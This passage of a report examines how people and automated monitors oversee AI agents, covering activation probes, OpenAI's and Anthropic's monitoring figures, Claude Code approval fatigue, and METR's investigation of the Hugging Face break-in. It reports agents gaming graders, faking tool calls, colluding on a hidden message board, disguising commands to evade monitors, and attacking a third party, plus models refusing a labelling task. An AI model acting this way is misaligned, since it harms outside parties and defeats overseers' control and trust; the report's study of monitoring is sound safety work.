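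| Honest security work | Ten at 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Brief cheating | Three at 0.90, seven at 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.90 |

An alert that goes off when the maximum exceeds 0.5 catches the cheating but also flags the run with one odd word. An alert based on the average has to go off at 0.3 to catch the cheating, and then it flags the security work too. An alert based on the average of the top three can separate the cheating from everything else here, but it would also flag an honest run with three odd words.

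Longer runs make the choice harder. If the brief cheating took place in a run of 1,000 tokens, with the rest still at 0.05, the average would be 0.053 and nobody would notice it. The maximum would still be 0.90, but it has more chances to go wrong. Suppose one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, and such errors occur independently. A stretch of 600 tokens would then raise a false alarm 0.6% of the time, and the 52,000-token run in the earlier example 41% of the time. Keeping the rate for the long run down to 1% would require no more than about one error in five million tokens. (In reality, errors probably cluster, which would make these rates somewhat lower.)

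Pooling also determines how early an alert can arrive. A maximum can set off an alarm as soon as the model processes the suspicious token, whereas the average for a whole run isn't known until the run ends.

### Probes for reward hacking

In September 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, tested probes for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended work. Its paper *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) covers three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests for agents. Depending on the model and test, 50% to 96% of runs involved reward hacking. These rates use a fairly broad definition that includes copying a solution from memory and reasoning about hidden tests, as well as more obvious cheating.

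Goodfire found the direction in the activations by subtracting average activations on simple, artificial code examples. To see what the direction represented, they looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described an AI system that cheated at converting aerial photographs into maps by hiding information it would need later. Neither passage is code, so the direction didn't just reflect a quirk of the programming examples.

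The same result suggests a possible source of false alarms. A direction that responds to an article about cheating might also respond when an honest agent reads such an article, or when a user asks the agent to investigate somebody else's cheating. A reviewer would need to see the user's request to tell these cases from actual cheating.

The probes caught cases that monitors reading the trace had missed, and they worked well on data outside their training set. This makes a probe a useful addition to a trace monitor. If each missed 20% of real cases, 4% would escape both if their misses were unrelated, and 20% if both missed the same cases. Goodfire's finding rules out a complete overlap, but using two monitors also adds their false alarms together.

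Reward hacking was so common in these runs that most alerts from any reasonable probe would be real. If a hypothetical probe caught 90% of hacks and wrongly flagged 5% of other runs, 95% of its alerts would be real when half of all runs involved hacking, but fewer than 2% would be when one in 1,000 did. The probes may therefore be more immediately useful in training, where cheating is frequent and developers can fix the task that encouraged it, than for finding rare misbehaviour among ordinary users' agents.

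Goodfire considers it completely infeasible for people to review everything, and cites an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. If each transcript were only 2,000 tokens long, one person reading at an average speed for 2,000 hours a year would need about 25,000 years to read them all.

### How accurate are descriptions of activations?

A probe can only detect a property that someone has thought of in advance. Tools that turn activations into text can also reveal things nobody anticipated, such as the purpose of the "No_macro_used" variable. The logit lens is a crude tool of this kind, since it gives only probabilities for single tokens. The natural language autoencoders in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper produce whole paragraphs.

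Those researchers trained a second copy of the model to recover the activation from the paragraph, which provides a way to check it. A common way to measure such a recovery compares the original activation h with the recovered one, ĥ:

share recovered = 1 − (squared distance from h to ĥ) / (squared distance from h to the average activation)

For a set of activations, both distances are averages over the set. A value of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the paragraphs were no more useful than guessing the average activation every time.

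A high value still doesn't show that every sentence is true, because the second copy can ignore an invented detail and recover h just as well. Researchers can test a claim by deleting it or reversing its meaning and repeating the recovery. If ĥ is just as close to h without the words "the model is hiding the tool's result", the recovery provides no evidence for that claim.

Another check is to compare methods. Li and colleagues compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a separate prompt and has a model describe its content. The two methods agreed on whether the model had committed to an answer at about 75% of steps. Where they disagreed, the logit lens was almost always more conservative. But methods that read the same activations can share mistakes. A stronger test is to change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description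 predicts, because an activation can contain information that the model never uses.

Anthropic already runs monitors on its models in use that are based on tools for turning activations into text, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). The approach is proving workable, but the company's interpretability team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team is moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could pay off within 18 months.

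These positions are compatible. Descriptions that are sometimes wrong can still be a good reason to open a transcript, because a reviewer can check them against the model's actions. Skipping a transcript because no description mentioned deception is much riskier, since the tool may have described the wrong thing or missed a thought that lasted only a few tokens.

### What a person gains from watching token by token

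Having a person watch probe scores live adds very little. Once someone has set a threshold, software can apply it to every token within milliseconds, while a person watching a chart of the scores can only apply the same rule later and less reliably. People are more useful for judging what a spike means. If the score spikes when an agent deletes files, a reviewer can check whether the user asked for the deletion. The reviewer needs the user's instructions and the text around the spike for this, but doesn't need a live chart.

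A description of a single token is usually too unreliable to trust alone, so a live reader would have to wait for several neighbouring descriptions to agree before drawing a conclusion. In the arithmetic run, the references to deception appeared only with the answer. Even a reader who understood them instantly could have prevented the misleading report only if the system held messages back before delivering them.

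Token-level detail is more useful after an alert. It can help a reviewer see whether a high score came from a plan to cheat or from the word "cheat" in a file the agent was reading, and a developer can use the answer to improve the probe. Reading the descriptions for the 20 tokens around a spike would take about eight minutes. The reviewer would need to pause the agent first, because Claude Fable 5.1 could write another 31,000 tokens in that time.

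## Human review in AI companies' live monitoring

AI companies use automated monitors to choose which transcripts people review. OpenAI has published the most about this work, which mainly covers agents that its own staff use. These agents help with research and model training, so they could do more harm by misbehaving than an agent editing a customer's spreadsheet could.

### OpenAI's first published system

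OpenAI first described its monitoring of internal coding agents in March 2026. The system covered 99.9% of the agents' traffic, and the rest came mainly from unusual or local set-ups. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was one of the company's most capable models at the time. It read everything an agent had seen and done, including the reasoning trace. The company sent the more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes.

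This review is delayed. At 45 tokens a second, the speed of GPT-6 Astra, an agent would produce another 81,000 tokens in half an hour, and the reviewer would still have to read the case. The review may come soon enough to stop a long scheme, but it would be too late to stop a deletion that takes one command.

The monitor found agents that disguised commands to get past monitoring, called other versions of themselves to avoid a restriction, or tried to upload files to the public internet. It found no sabotage or scheming. In one case, after an automated process had asked a model for the time hundreds of times, the model began replying with instructions to delete the sender's login keys. OpenAI thought the model was extremely confused, while some outside readers thought it was trying to make the messages stop, so people can disagree about such a case even when they have the whole transcript.

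The monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity from tens of millions of transcripts, a rate of 0.001% to 0.01%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) gives the same range for the share of internal coding runs that OpenAI escalated for review. Reviewing all 1,000 alerts at ten minutes each would take one person 167 hours, or about a month of work. The monitor in the earlier example, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would have raised at least 100,000 false alarms on the same transcripts.

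The low alert rate makes human review manageable, but it doesn't show that the monitor was accurate. Even if every moderate alert had been false, the false-alarm rate at that severity could not have been much above 0.01%. At that rate, the example monitor caught six in ten real cases, and at 0.001% it caught fewer than four in ten. OpenAI's monitor may be much better than the example, but the number of alerts can't show whether it is. OpenAI also found that the monitor had flagged everything its employees independently reported, but this is weak evidence too, because employees are most likely to notice obvious misbehaviour.

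### Four automated layers before a person

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a newer system with four automated layers and people at the end.

| Layer | Who or what does the checking |
|---|---|
| 0 | Probes, which score the model's activations |
| 1 | An AI model that reviews the agent's work |
| 2 | An AI agent that investigates suspicious cases |
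| 3 | A wider automated investigation |
| Last | People, who decide how to respond |

The order makes sense because probes take so little compute to run. The investigating agent uses more compute than a single reading by a model, but it can look for evidence that such a reading would miss. A wider investigation could help with misbehaviour spread over several steps or runs, as in the example of the deleted experiment.

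The software may therefore have gathered much of the evidence before a person opens a case. This could help a great deal, because the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment usually recognised a defect once they had evidence of it. But a reviewer who starts from an automated investigation may accept its conclusions too readily.

The system also passes on a random 5% of the activity that it hasn't flagged. Each missed case has only a one-in-20 chance of a second look, so the sample is more useful for estimating how many cases were missed than for catching them. Every real case found in it suggests about 20 among all the unflagged activity. But if few cases were missed, the sample may contain none of them. If the first check had missed 20 cases, the sample would include at least one of them 64% of the time, and it would take 59 missed cases to raise that chance to 95%. At a million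 transcripts a day, the sample would contain about 50,000, so software has to review most of them, and any case that the software also misses will stay hidden.

OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports gaps in the coverage of the July 2026 monitoring system, found during a three-week test by employees of METR and Redwood Research.

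Monitoring is only one of OpenAI's protections. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests for internal use, and safeguards that block some actions. A missed alert leads to harm only if the other protections also fail.

### Replaying recorded incidents

OpenAI tested the monitors by running recorded incidents through them, including the Hugging Face incident, a hack involving a swarm of the company's own agents (described in the next section). The monitors flagged 79.6% of the recorded cases as urgent. At two lower thresholds, the share rose to 90.3% and 91.4%.

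Lowering the threshold once caught about half of the remaining cases, but lowering it again caught only about one more in every 100. The other 8.6% apparently didn't look suspicious enough to be flagged at any of the three thresholds. Lowering it a third time might produce many more alerts without catching those cases, so a different kind of monitor would probably help more.

Missing a fifth of the urgent cases is less serious if several of those cases come from the same incident, because the company needs only one alert to start investigating. If each of three related transcripts had an independent 80% chance of raising an alert, the chance of missing all three would be under 1%. But related transcripts are likely to share whatever made one of them hard to catch, so the real chance would be higher.

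OpenAI's tests on recorded incidents also leave out misbehaviour that nobody has noticed. If the company improved its monitors after studying an incident, they should do better on that incident than on a new one. OpenAI supplements these tests with simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and attempts to defeat the monitors.

The share of recorded cases flagged as urgent ranged from 20.4% to 79.6% across the monitoring models OpenAI compared. A company could therefore monitor all of its traffic and still miss most serious cases because it chose the wrong model. But we can't tell whether the lowest-scoring model was worse at recognising misbehaviour or was less likely to flag anything as urgent. We would need the false-alarm rate to distinguish the two, as with human watchers.

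An outside test, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), compared several AI auditors, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on transcripts that human reviewers had labelled for METR. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. In one easy case, every auditor caught OpenAI's o3 editing the function that graded its work so that the function always gave a passing score. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts at all. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but a company that switched its monitor to a new model without checking could run into the same problem.

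A 5% false-alarm rate would produce 500,000 false alarms in ten million harmless transcripts. OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderate alerts from at least ten million transcripts. In use, the auditors would need a far lower false-alarm rate than in this test, so they would catch less misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors aren't suitable when catching nearly every case is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

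Estimation is easier because a company can correct for errors in the total without knowing which alerts are wrong. If a monitor flags a share q of all runs, with hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, the estimated prevalence is:

prevalence = (q − f) / (h − f)

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring as one of three ways to measure alignment, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Developers can estimate how often a model misbehaves by correcting the share of runs a monitor flags for the monitor's error rates. For example, if a monitor catches 80% of bad runs, wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and flags 6% of all runs, then about 1.3% of runs contain real misbehaviour. This correction works badly for very rare behaviour. If one run in 100,000 were bad, a false-alarm rate of 5.01% instead of 5% would add more flags than all the bad runs together.

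### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI hasn't said how many alerts each reviewer handles, how often its monitors raise false alarms, or how many real cases its reviewers miss.

The number of alerts per reviewer and the false-alarm rate would show how rushed reviewers are and how rarely they see a real case. The reviewers' own misses may matter most. If a monitor marks 80% of real cases as urgent and reviewers correctly judge 70% of those, the company acts on only 56% of real cases, though a test of the monitor alone would give 80%.

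Outside assessors could check some of this human review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests examining the queues of escalated cases and how reviewers handled past alerts, including whether they acted quickly enough to prevent harm. It also warns that assessors' findings could soon go out of date because companies keep changing their monitoring.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

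Anthropic has reported that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. The monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week.

| | OpenAI, March 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts monitored | Tens of millions in total | About 50 to 100 million a week |
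| Alerts | About 1,000 of moderate severity | About 100,000 a week |
| Alerts per million transcripts | 10 to 100 | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Transcripts sent to people, per million | 10 to 100 | 0.5 to 1 |

The table shows that software does nearly all the reading at both companies. It can't show whose monitors are more sensitive, because the companies may define an alert differently. At Anthropic, only one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a person, which comes to 50 a week. One person working 40 hours a week could spend 48 minutes on each of these. Spending ten minutes on every flagged transcript would take 417 people working the same hours.

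Those 50 may be well or poorly chosen. If 10 transcripts in a million contained real misbehaviour, as in the earlier example, there would be 500 to 1,000 cases a week, at least ten times the number of transcripts people read. The true number may be much lower. But at these volumes, people can only check the worst cases and look for faults in the filters, so most ordinary misbehaviour will go undetected unless software catches it.

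The filters after the first alert therefore need testing as much as the monitors do. Anthropic tests its monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing actions that a harmful model might take, and reports how often the monitors flag them. It doesn't report how many of these transcripts pass the later filters and reach a reviewer. Since 99.95% of flagged transcripts never reach one, a high flagging rate is weak evidence that a reviewer would see an attack.

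Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a comparable account of its monitoring.

### Users who approve an agent's actions

Many users of coding agents also do a kind of live review, because the agent asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The user knows what they asked for and can stop the action before it happens, which a professional reviewer who sees an alert half an hour later cannot do. But the requests interrupt the user's other work, and nearly all are for harmless actions, while a professional usually sees only cases that software has flagged.

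Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97% by August 2026. Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they are approving. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because a careful user would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were safe.

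Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated classifier. The figures in the table are calculated from the published totals.

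| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

In this test, the testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. If both had checked every command, they would have caught 943 instead of the classifier's 937, raising the share only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers blocked 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, which suggests that the commands it missed were also difficult for people to recognize.

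The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after at least 50 earlier requests. This looks like the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have included more who clicked quickly from the start.

Anthropic sells the agent and has an interest in interrupting its users less. The testers had no projects at risk, so people working on their own code might be more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers blocked harmless commands. If they blocked 3% of them, the rate at which ordinary users reject requests, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8, close to the 0.7 that Park and colleagues' readers scored when a reasoning trace had a missing step. The harmful commands were supposed to be obvious, so most testers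 were probably not reading them.

People do push back on other questions. Anthropic finds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections must be about taste or a misunderstood request, so they don't show that users would spot a dangerous plan. But they do suggest that people read plans, which come up less often and concern something the user cares about.

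Many users respond to constant permission requests by switching them off, as hospital staff sometimes do with alarms. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. If these users don't have an automated check, the AI's actions often go unchecked.

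### What replaced the prompts

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, the agent submits each action to a classifier that can block it, instead of asking the user.

In an early version that Anthropic described, actions that couldn't change anything, such as reading or searching files, went ahead without a check. So did edits to files inside the project, because the user could inspect and reverse them later. Everything else went to an AI model, which first made a quick yes-or-no decision and was instructed to block when in doubt. If its first decision was to block the action, the model reviewed the same information again, this time reasoning before it decided.

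The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's reasoning or the results from its tools. Anthropic removed the reasoning so that the agent couldn't use it to get a command approved, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. A monitor that reads reasoning traces could still catch an agent whose commands look harmless, so the two methods can complement each other.

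| Actions tested | After the quick check | After both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by staff's agents: harmless ones blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request: missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The second check removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but then wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. A user who was paying attention would know whether they had agreed to that, so people are better placed to judge permission than whether a command is technically dangerous.

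False alarms are less of a burden here than in a hospital or on a security team, because when the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way to do the task and nobody has to read an alert. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user decides what happens next. Anthropic reports that in one internal case, auto mode stopped an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data but tried to use a role with full control of the account.

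Records from ordinary use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers because users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each. An AI model also judged the harm, and the sample leaves out sessions that the safety systems failed to flag.

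### Every action or only the exceptions

The best argument for having people review only exceptions is that their attention is limited and routine approvals waste it. A user who sees 100 harmless requests before a dangerous one gets used to clicking "approve". A company's reviewers would face the same problem on a larger scale if they had to check every action. With fewer cases, they could read the evidence and find out what the user had asked for. The agent would also spend less time waiting for them.

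However, an automated monitor may share the agent's weaknesses. If a model has learned to hide its aims, another copy of it might deliberately not report them. OpenAI responded to this concern in March by saying that it checked each run several times with different monitors, including older models, and that most of the misbehaviour it had found came from agents too eager to finish their task. This is reassuring about misbehaviour the monitors can detect, but the company can't know that they can catch a scheming model until they have caught one.

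Human reviewers protect against failures in live monitoring only if they notice what the monitors miss. Anthropic's testers rarely did, and professional reviewers could not expect to find such rare cases by reading random transcripts. People are more likely to discover a blind spot by investigating a strange case in depth or by deliberately attacking the monitors, as outside testers did at OpenAI.

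The case for human approval is strongest when an action is irreversible and the user knows something the monitor doesn't. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Asking for approval only for these changes would reduce the number of requests, but even testers who had seen few requests missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Each request would also need to make the danger hard to overlook, for example by showing what the command would delete and that the user never asked for the deletion.

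## The Hugging Face incident and the reading of its transcripts

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI already monitored most of its staff's coding agents, but its monitors did not run on this test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

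METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains what the agents were trying to do. About 95% of them were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they worked together on ways to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that program worked. The attack couldn't have raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the program didn't run the check they were trying to get around.

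### Eight days without an alert

The dates below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first note asking other agents for help |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
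| 5 July | After another alert, staff take the affected service offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in |
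| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

The agents first extracted secret data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. OpenAI's next alert came more than eight days later, at 12:03 on 19 July. In between, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

People had seen warning signs much earlier. On 27 June, on-call staff correctly traced the alert to ExploitGym and to agents using a message board, but advised that the test could continue. They may have expected a hacking test to produce activity that looks like hacking. Their findings also didn't reach the leaders who dealt with the alert on 5 July, who didn't know about the message board or realise how much the agents were communicating.

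Faster detection might not have helped in June, because staff knew the main facts and still let the test run. OpenAI has since changed its rules so that staff receive the most severe alerts at any hour and must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the June alert had been classed as most severe, this rule would have required staff to pause the test, because the activity was real.

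A response within half an hour would probably have been fast enough to limit this attack. After first stealing data, the agents took more than 11 hours to start running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and up to 13 more to gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers. But on 19 July, OpenAI didn't begin stopping the test until five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from one of its storage services.

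OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since those monitors flagged most of the recorded cases in the replay described earlier. However, OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors it used in its investigation. If its current monitors share those improvements, they may do worse on a new kind of attack than on this one.

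### What a live reader would have seen

The agents didn't hide their intentions in their reasoning. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." Anyone who read that and knew that HF meant Hugging Face would have had good reason to stop the agent. Reading the reasoning trace could therefore have worked in this case, although newer models reveal less in theirs.

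The difficulty would have been choosing which agent to watch. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. If there were at least 20,000, no more than 6% used the message board. A person watching one agent at random would therefore probably have seen one that never used it.

The message board would have been a better place to look. Agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in a little over five days, or about nine a minute on average. That is fewer than the 24 items a minute at which listeners in the vigilance experiments began to lose sensitivity, although the board was much busier at its peak. But the messages were hard to understand because agents wrote them as long strings of abbreviations and capital letters. METR's investigators often needed the surrounding transcript to work out what a message meant.

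### Decades of reading in six days

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between late July and mid-August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. The two sides agreed on seven questions, most of them similar to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations.

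They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens, but OpenAI withheld some exact figures. The table shows how long one person would take to read 1,300 transcripts of various average lengths, reading 238 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

| Average length of a transcript | Total tokens | Hours of reading | Years of work |
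|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 1.3 billion | 68,000 | 34 |
| 3 million tokens | 3.9 billion | 205,000 | 102 |
| 5 million tokens | 6.5 billion | 341,000 | 171 |

Even at the shortest of these lengths, three people reading 12 hours a day for all six days would have finished only four transcripts. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI first let them process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and finally to 400 million, which is as much as 1.26 million average readers could read in a minute.

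They needed this speed because they ran 12 separate searches of the whole set of transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alter the record. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, 12 passes would take about 33 hours at the first limit and just over three hours at the last.

The $400,000 comes to roughly $300 a transcript, including the repeated searches and later analysis. Paying someone $50 an hour to read a million-token transcript once would cost about $2,600.

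### What the AI readers got wrong

In each search, GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the most relevant entries from every part of a transcript, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated entries along with some random ones, looked up the context and wrote reports.

Some of the errors were simple. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

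The AI readers also overlooked behaviour that nobody had described to them precisely. Some of the agents under investigation had learned to fake tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. An early search for deception found none of these cases. A later search specifically for tampering found it in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, but still missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. Similarly, in the earlier experiment, AI checkers caught far more reasoning errors after researchers described the types of error.

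Small changes in a definition could also change the results considerably. One search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches, which used looser criteria and included some other kinds of cheating, found a share of around 50%.

Bias was harder to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked another AI agent to look again, and it suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the message board had approved the change and the attacking agent may have believed the code's owner had too. The message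 board approval came from other agents in the attack.

People can make a similar mistake. In the earlier study of an agent that used a web browser, people who accepted its wrong answers often said it had followed a reasonable process. An AI reader may also mislead investigators if it is the same model as the agent under review. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately. They found no specific case of this, but weren't confident they would have noticed one.

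METR thinks better instructions could have prevented some of these problems, and that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. However, the investigators had only days, and just reading the transcripts would have taken decades.

### What people read and checked

The investigators read many of the messages themselves, as well as passages from many transcripts. AI agents chose most of the passages, OpenAI's researchers pointed out some, and others were random. The investigators also interviewed nine of those researchers.

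The investigators had to check the AI agents' reports, which ran to well over 1,000 pages. An average reader would need about 34 hours to read them, at the page length used earlier. That is around 2,000 times less than the shortest estimate for the transcripts, but the investigators still didn't have time to use much of the analysis from three of the 12 searches, including the one for agents that evaded security checks.

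Reading the passages an AI agent has selected can show whether it described them correctly, but not which passages it missed. To find out what was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent look for the transcript of whoever had written each one.

On their second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the AI agent could trace only three of them. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six, so the AI agent had missed half of those it could have found. Even so, the test correctly showed that most of the relevant transcripts were missing, which the investigators could not have learned by reading the 285 more carefully. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, and when the investigators repeated the test with 100 new messages, they could link 99 to an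 agent in the set.

They also had to estimate when each action took place, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. As with tracing the messages, they could test their method against some known answers. They hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from the times around it. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the correct time, but the worst was nine hours off.

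Faked tool calls were a more serious problem, because a false record can mislead even a perfect reader. Those the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST" instead. The agent then wrote openly in its reasoning that the trick had worked. The investigators also searched for agents that manipulated their own reasoning to fool the scoring program and found no evidence of it, so the reasoning helped expose false entries elsewhere in the transcript.

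OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scoring programs and monitors read. But the investigators found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different records. METR can't rule out larger deceptions that left no trace, but considers them unlikely because it would have expected to see some intermediate attempts.

### Testing AI readers against human labels

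METR's doubts prompted Hall and Thompson to run the test of AI auditors described earlier. They used MALT, a collection of transcripts in which AI models work on METR's test tasks. In 2025, METR had people label some of them for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson tested the three newer models already named, as well as GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano from METR's original study.

The best auditors caught about 80% of the sandbagging, but this is a less reliable guide to real use than the higher figure for reward hacking. Researchers had typically produced the sandbagging by telling a model to do badly, then removing those instructions from its reasoning. A model that hid its abilities without being told to might leave different evidence. Both figures also measure agreement with human reviewers, so they leave out any cases the reviewers missed.

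At scale, false alarms would take up a lot of reviewers' time. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a projection of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real cases caught. Reviewing those 5,000 alerts at ten minutes each would take 833 hours. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a 98% hit rate, the projection also implies that about one transcript in 30 contains misbehaviour, far more than a company should expect in ordinary use.

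The next table applies those two rates to the Hugging Face transcripts and to the earlier example of a company with a million transcripts a day. The figure of 700 attackers is an estimate from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's searches, but the table uses it as if it were exact.

| | Hugging Face transcripts | A day's ordinary transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 700 of 1,300 | 10 of 1,000,000 |
| Real cases caught | 686 | 9.8 |
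| False alarms | 30 | 50,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 96% | 0.02% |

In the Hugging Face column, the auditor would flag 716 transcripts, which is close to the true number of attackers, 700. Correcting for its known error rates would bring the estimate to 700. The auditor would miss 14 attackers and wrongly flag 30 other agents, but neither error would change the conclusion that about half of the agents in the set had joined the attack.

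This is why Hall and Thompson recommend such auditors for estimates but not for catching every case. Misses and false alarms partly cancel out in an estimate, but a single miss could give investigators the wrong answer if they want to know whether any agent hid its tampering.

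## Trials of triage, summaries and planted test cases

Hall and Thompson could count what their AI auditors missed only because people had already labelled the transcripts. Cancer screening has a better check because missed cancers usually cause symptoms later and end up in hospital records. Researchers can use those records to test whether software can choose what people look at without leaving out important cases.

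### A randomised trial in breast screening

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). In the Swedish MASAI trial, software selected which scans both would read. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to standard double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. On scans scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists could display only after finishing their own reading.

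The researchers then waited to see which women developed cancer between screenings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published those results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines the two papers, with the number of later cancers calculated from the published rates.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
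| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared later | about 82 | about 93 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

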